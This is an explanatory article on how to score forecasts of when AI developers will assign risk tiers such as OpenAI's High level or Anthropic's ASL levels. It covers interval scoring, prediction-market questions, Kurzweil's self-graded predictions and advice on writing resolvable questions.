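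A baseline forecast of one in three matches how often OpenAI's tiers rose in the 2026 comparisons, but nobody could have calculated that rate when the survey opened. A constant forecast of 50% isn't obviously right either. Anyone who chooses between the two after seeing the results can make the survey look good or bad, so the scorer should publish the baseline before seeing them.

### Forecasting a date

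The EU's duty requires developers to estimate when a model will exceed a tier, rather than whether it will do so by a particular day. A time range by itself is hard to score. A developer that expects to cross a threshold "between 2027 and 2035" will probably be right, because a wide range works like a tolerance band that the developer chooses.

The developer can fix this by stating how likely the range is to contain the answer. For an 80% range, with a 10% chance left on each side, a standard proper score is

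score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the answer falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Suppose one developer forecasts a range from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, another forecasts the start of 2027 to the start of 2035, and both cross the threshold in the middle of 2029. The first scores 7, which is 2 for the width of its range in years plus 10 × 0.5 for missing by six months. The second scores 8 for its width alone, so the narrower forecast scores better despite its miss. If the narrower forecast had missed by a year, it would have scored 12, which is worse than the wider one.

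Some respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 80% ranges for their numerical forecasts, and the reliability of these ranges varied widely by question. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, contained the correct answer, compared with 58% of those for AI companies' revenue. But all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, so a single surprise can make many of them miss.

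A probability distribution over dates is more informative than a range. On the forecasting site Manifold, the market *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?* let traders bet on ten dates. An undated copy of the market shows a 20% chance that this would happen before the second half of 2026, 31% before the first half of 2027, and 72% before the second half of 2030.

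OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in November 2026. If a scorer treats each date as a yes/no question, as the ranked probability score (RPS) treats each threshold, the average squared error over the ten dates is 0.175.

But "before H2 2026" could also mean before that half-year ends. On that reading, the market had given only a 20% chance to something that happened, and the average error rises to 0.235. A calendar date would have avoided this ambiguity. Neither figure is a good measure of the traders' skill, because all ten answers follow from one event.

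Counting a precautionary tier can shift the answer to a forecasting question by much more than six months. Metaculus has a question, opened in July 2025, on when OpenAI will first report that a model has achieved High and Critical in biology and chemistry. Its only forecaster gave April 14, 2026 for High and August 16, 2027 for Critical. The date for High was most of a year too late if treating a model as High counts, because OpenAI did that in the summer of 2025. It was too early if OpenAI has to conclude that the model has the ability, because the company was still describing Astra's biology tier as a precaution in September 2026.

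### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many long-range technology forecasts about 2009, and he chose the grades for them afterwards. Of the 147 he graded, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

Kurzweil reported an accuracy of 86%, which includes the "essentially correct" predictions. Counting only the entirely correct ones gives 78%, while adding the partially correct ones to the 86% gives 98%. As with risk tiers, the grades are ordered, so the reported accuracy depends on the lowest grade that counts as a success.

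The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-step scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Their ratings put his accuracy well below 86%. Removing Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category lowers his score by only 8 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap. Most of the difference must come from who graded the predictions and how they read them.

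Independent graders are an improvement, but on a five-step scale a scorer can still choose whether to count "weakly true" as a success. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities for his predictions, so no one can tell which he was most confident in. Without a baseline, even a success rate that everyone agreed on wouldn't show whether the predictions were hard to make.

### Writing a question that can be scored

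Most of these problems are avoidable if the person writing the question settles a few things before anyone makes a forecast.

A question should first specify the scale by citing a dated version of the developer's policy and copying out the definitions, as the Manifold market on AI self-improvement does with OpenAI's framework of April 15, 2025. Another market, *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first by an LLM*, uses the definitions as they stood on December 19, 2023.

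Fixing the definitions has a drawback, because the developer may stop using them. One option in that second market is a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", but OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its framework, so somebody else would have to decide whether a model had reached that level. The question should therefore name a substitute judge or state that it becomes void in that case. Forecasters could also give a separate probability that the developer will change the scale, which would have been useful in early 2025.

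The question also has to specify who assigns the tier and what counts as assigning it. *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies as ASL-3?* is careful in most respects. It specifies version 1.0 of Anthropic's standard, requires a clear public disclosure that a model qualifies, uses the date when the model finished training, and covers what happens if Anthropic stops disclosing such findings.

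Even so, it didn't cover the possibility that Anthropic would apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, or stop using "ASL-3" to describe models. A related market, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3 qualifies because of misuse risks rather than autonomy risks*, needed extra criteria in May 2025 to match its old risk categories to Anthropic's new thresholds.

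A newer question shows how hard it is to cover every case. The forecasting site FutureSearch asks whether Anthropic will formally place a model in the equivalent of ASL-4 by a date in May 2027. Either a formal statement that a model has crossed any of three thresholds or the use of equivalent safeguards would count. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had determined it met its threshold for AI research. But Anthropic based this on expected progress, not on the observed abilities of its current models. FutureSearch regards the filing as a strong precursor that doesn't resolve the question by itself. Another reader could easily disagree, and separate questions for each threshold would at least confine the dispute to one question.

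Whoever resolves the questions shouldn't have a stake in the answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the AI Digest questions and choosing the scoring method, had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. That kept Lifland from gaining publicly from a favourable decision. A developer forecasting its own tiers under the EU Code has a more serious conflict, because it both predicts and assigns the tier. It could make its forecast come true by delaying a model or taking a stricter view of the evidence.

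Forecasters should give a probability for every threshold on the scale. The survey covered only one threshold per risk, so a forecaster who gave cybersecurity a 60% chance of reaching Medium might have given High a 5% or a 40% chance. The Metaculus question on biology and chemistry is better in this respect because it covers both High and Critical. Metaculus has a similar question about levels 4 and 5 of Anthropic's scale for AI research. It stays open until 2041, although Anthropic had already rewritten its policy by 2026.

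The last thing to specify is the baseline, including the starting level and its source. The survey's revenue question shows how much this can matter. It gave respondents a combined figure of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the starting figure by two or three, so the error carried through to their forecasts. That explains only part of their miss, because even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, and the answer was $30.4 billion.

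Suppose a forecasting question opens on October 1, 2026: what is the highest AI self-improvement tier that OpenAI will assign to any model it releases by the end of the year? The question uses the April 2025 definitions, counts precautionary tiers, and records the starting tier as below High. The published baseline gives a 20% chance of High or above and a 2% chance of Critical. A forecaster gives 45% and 5%.

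OpenAI then rates GPT-6.2 Astra High. Adding up the squared errors at the two thresholds gives

forecaster = 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305

baseline = 0.80² + 0.02² = 0.640

so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.305 / 0.640, or 0.52. If the forecaster had only named the likeliest tier, the answer would have been "below High", the same as the baseline's. Near-miss credit would have marked both correct, and nobody could have seen that one of them had given the rise more than twice the probability.
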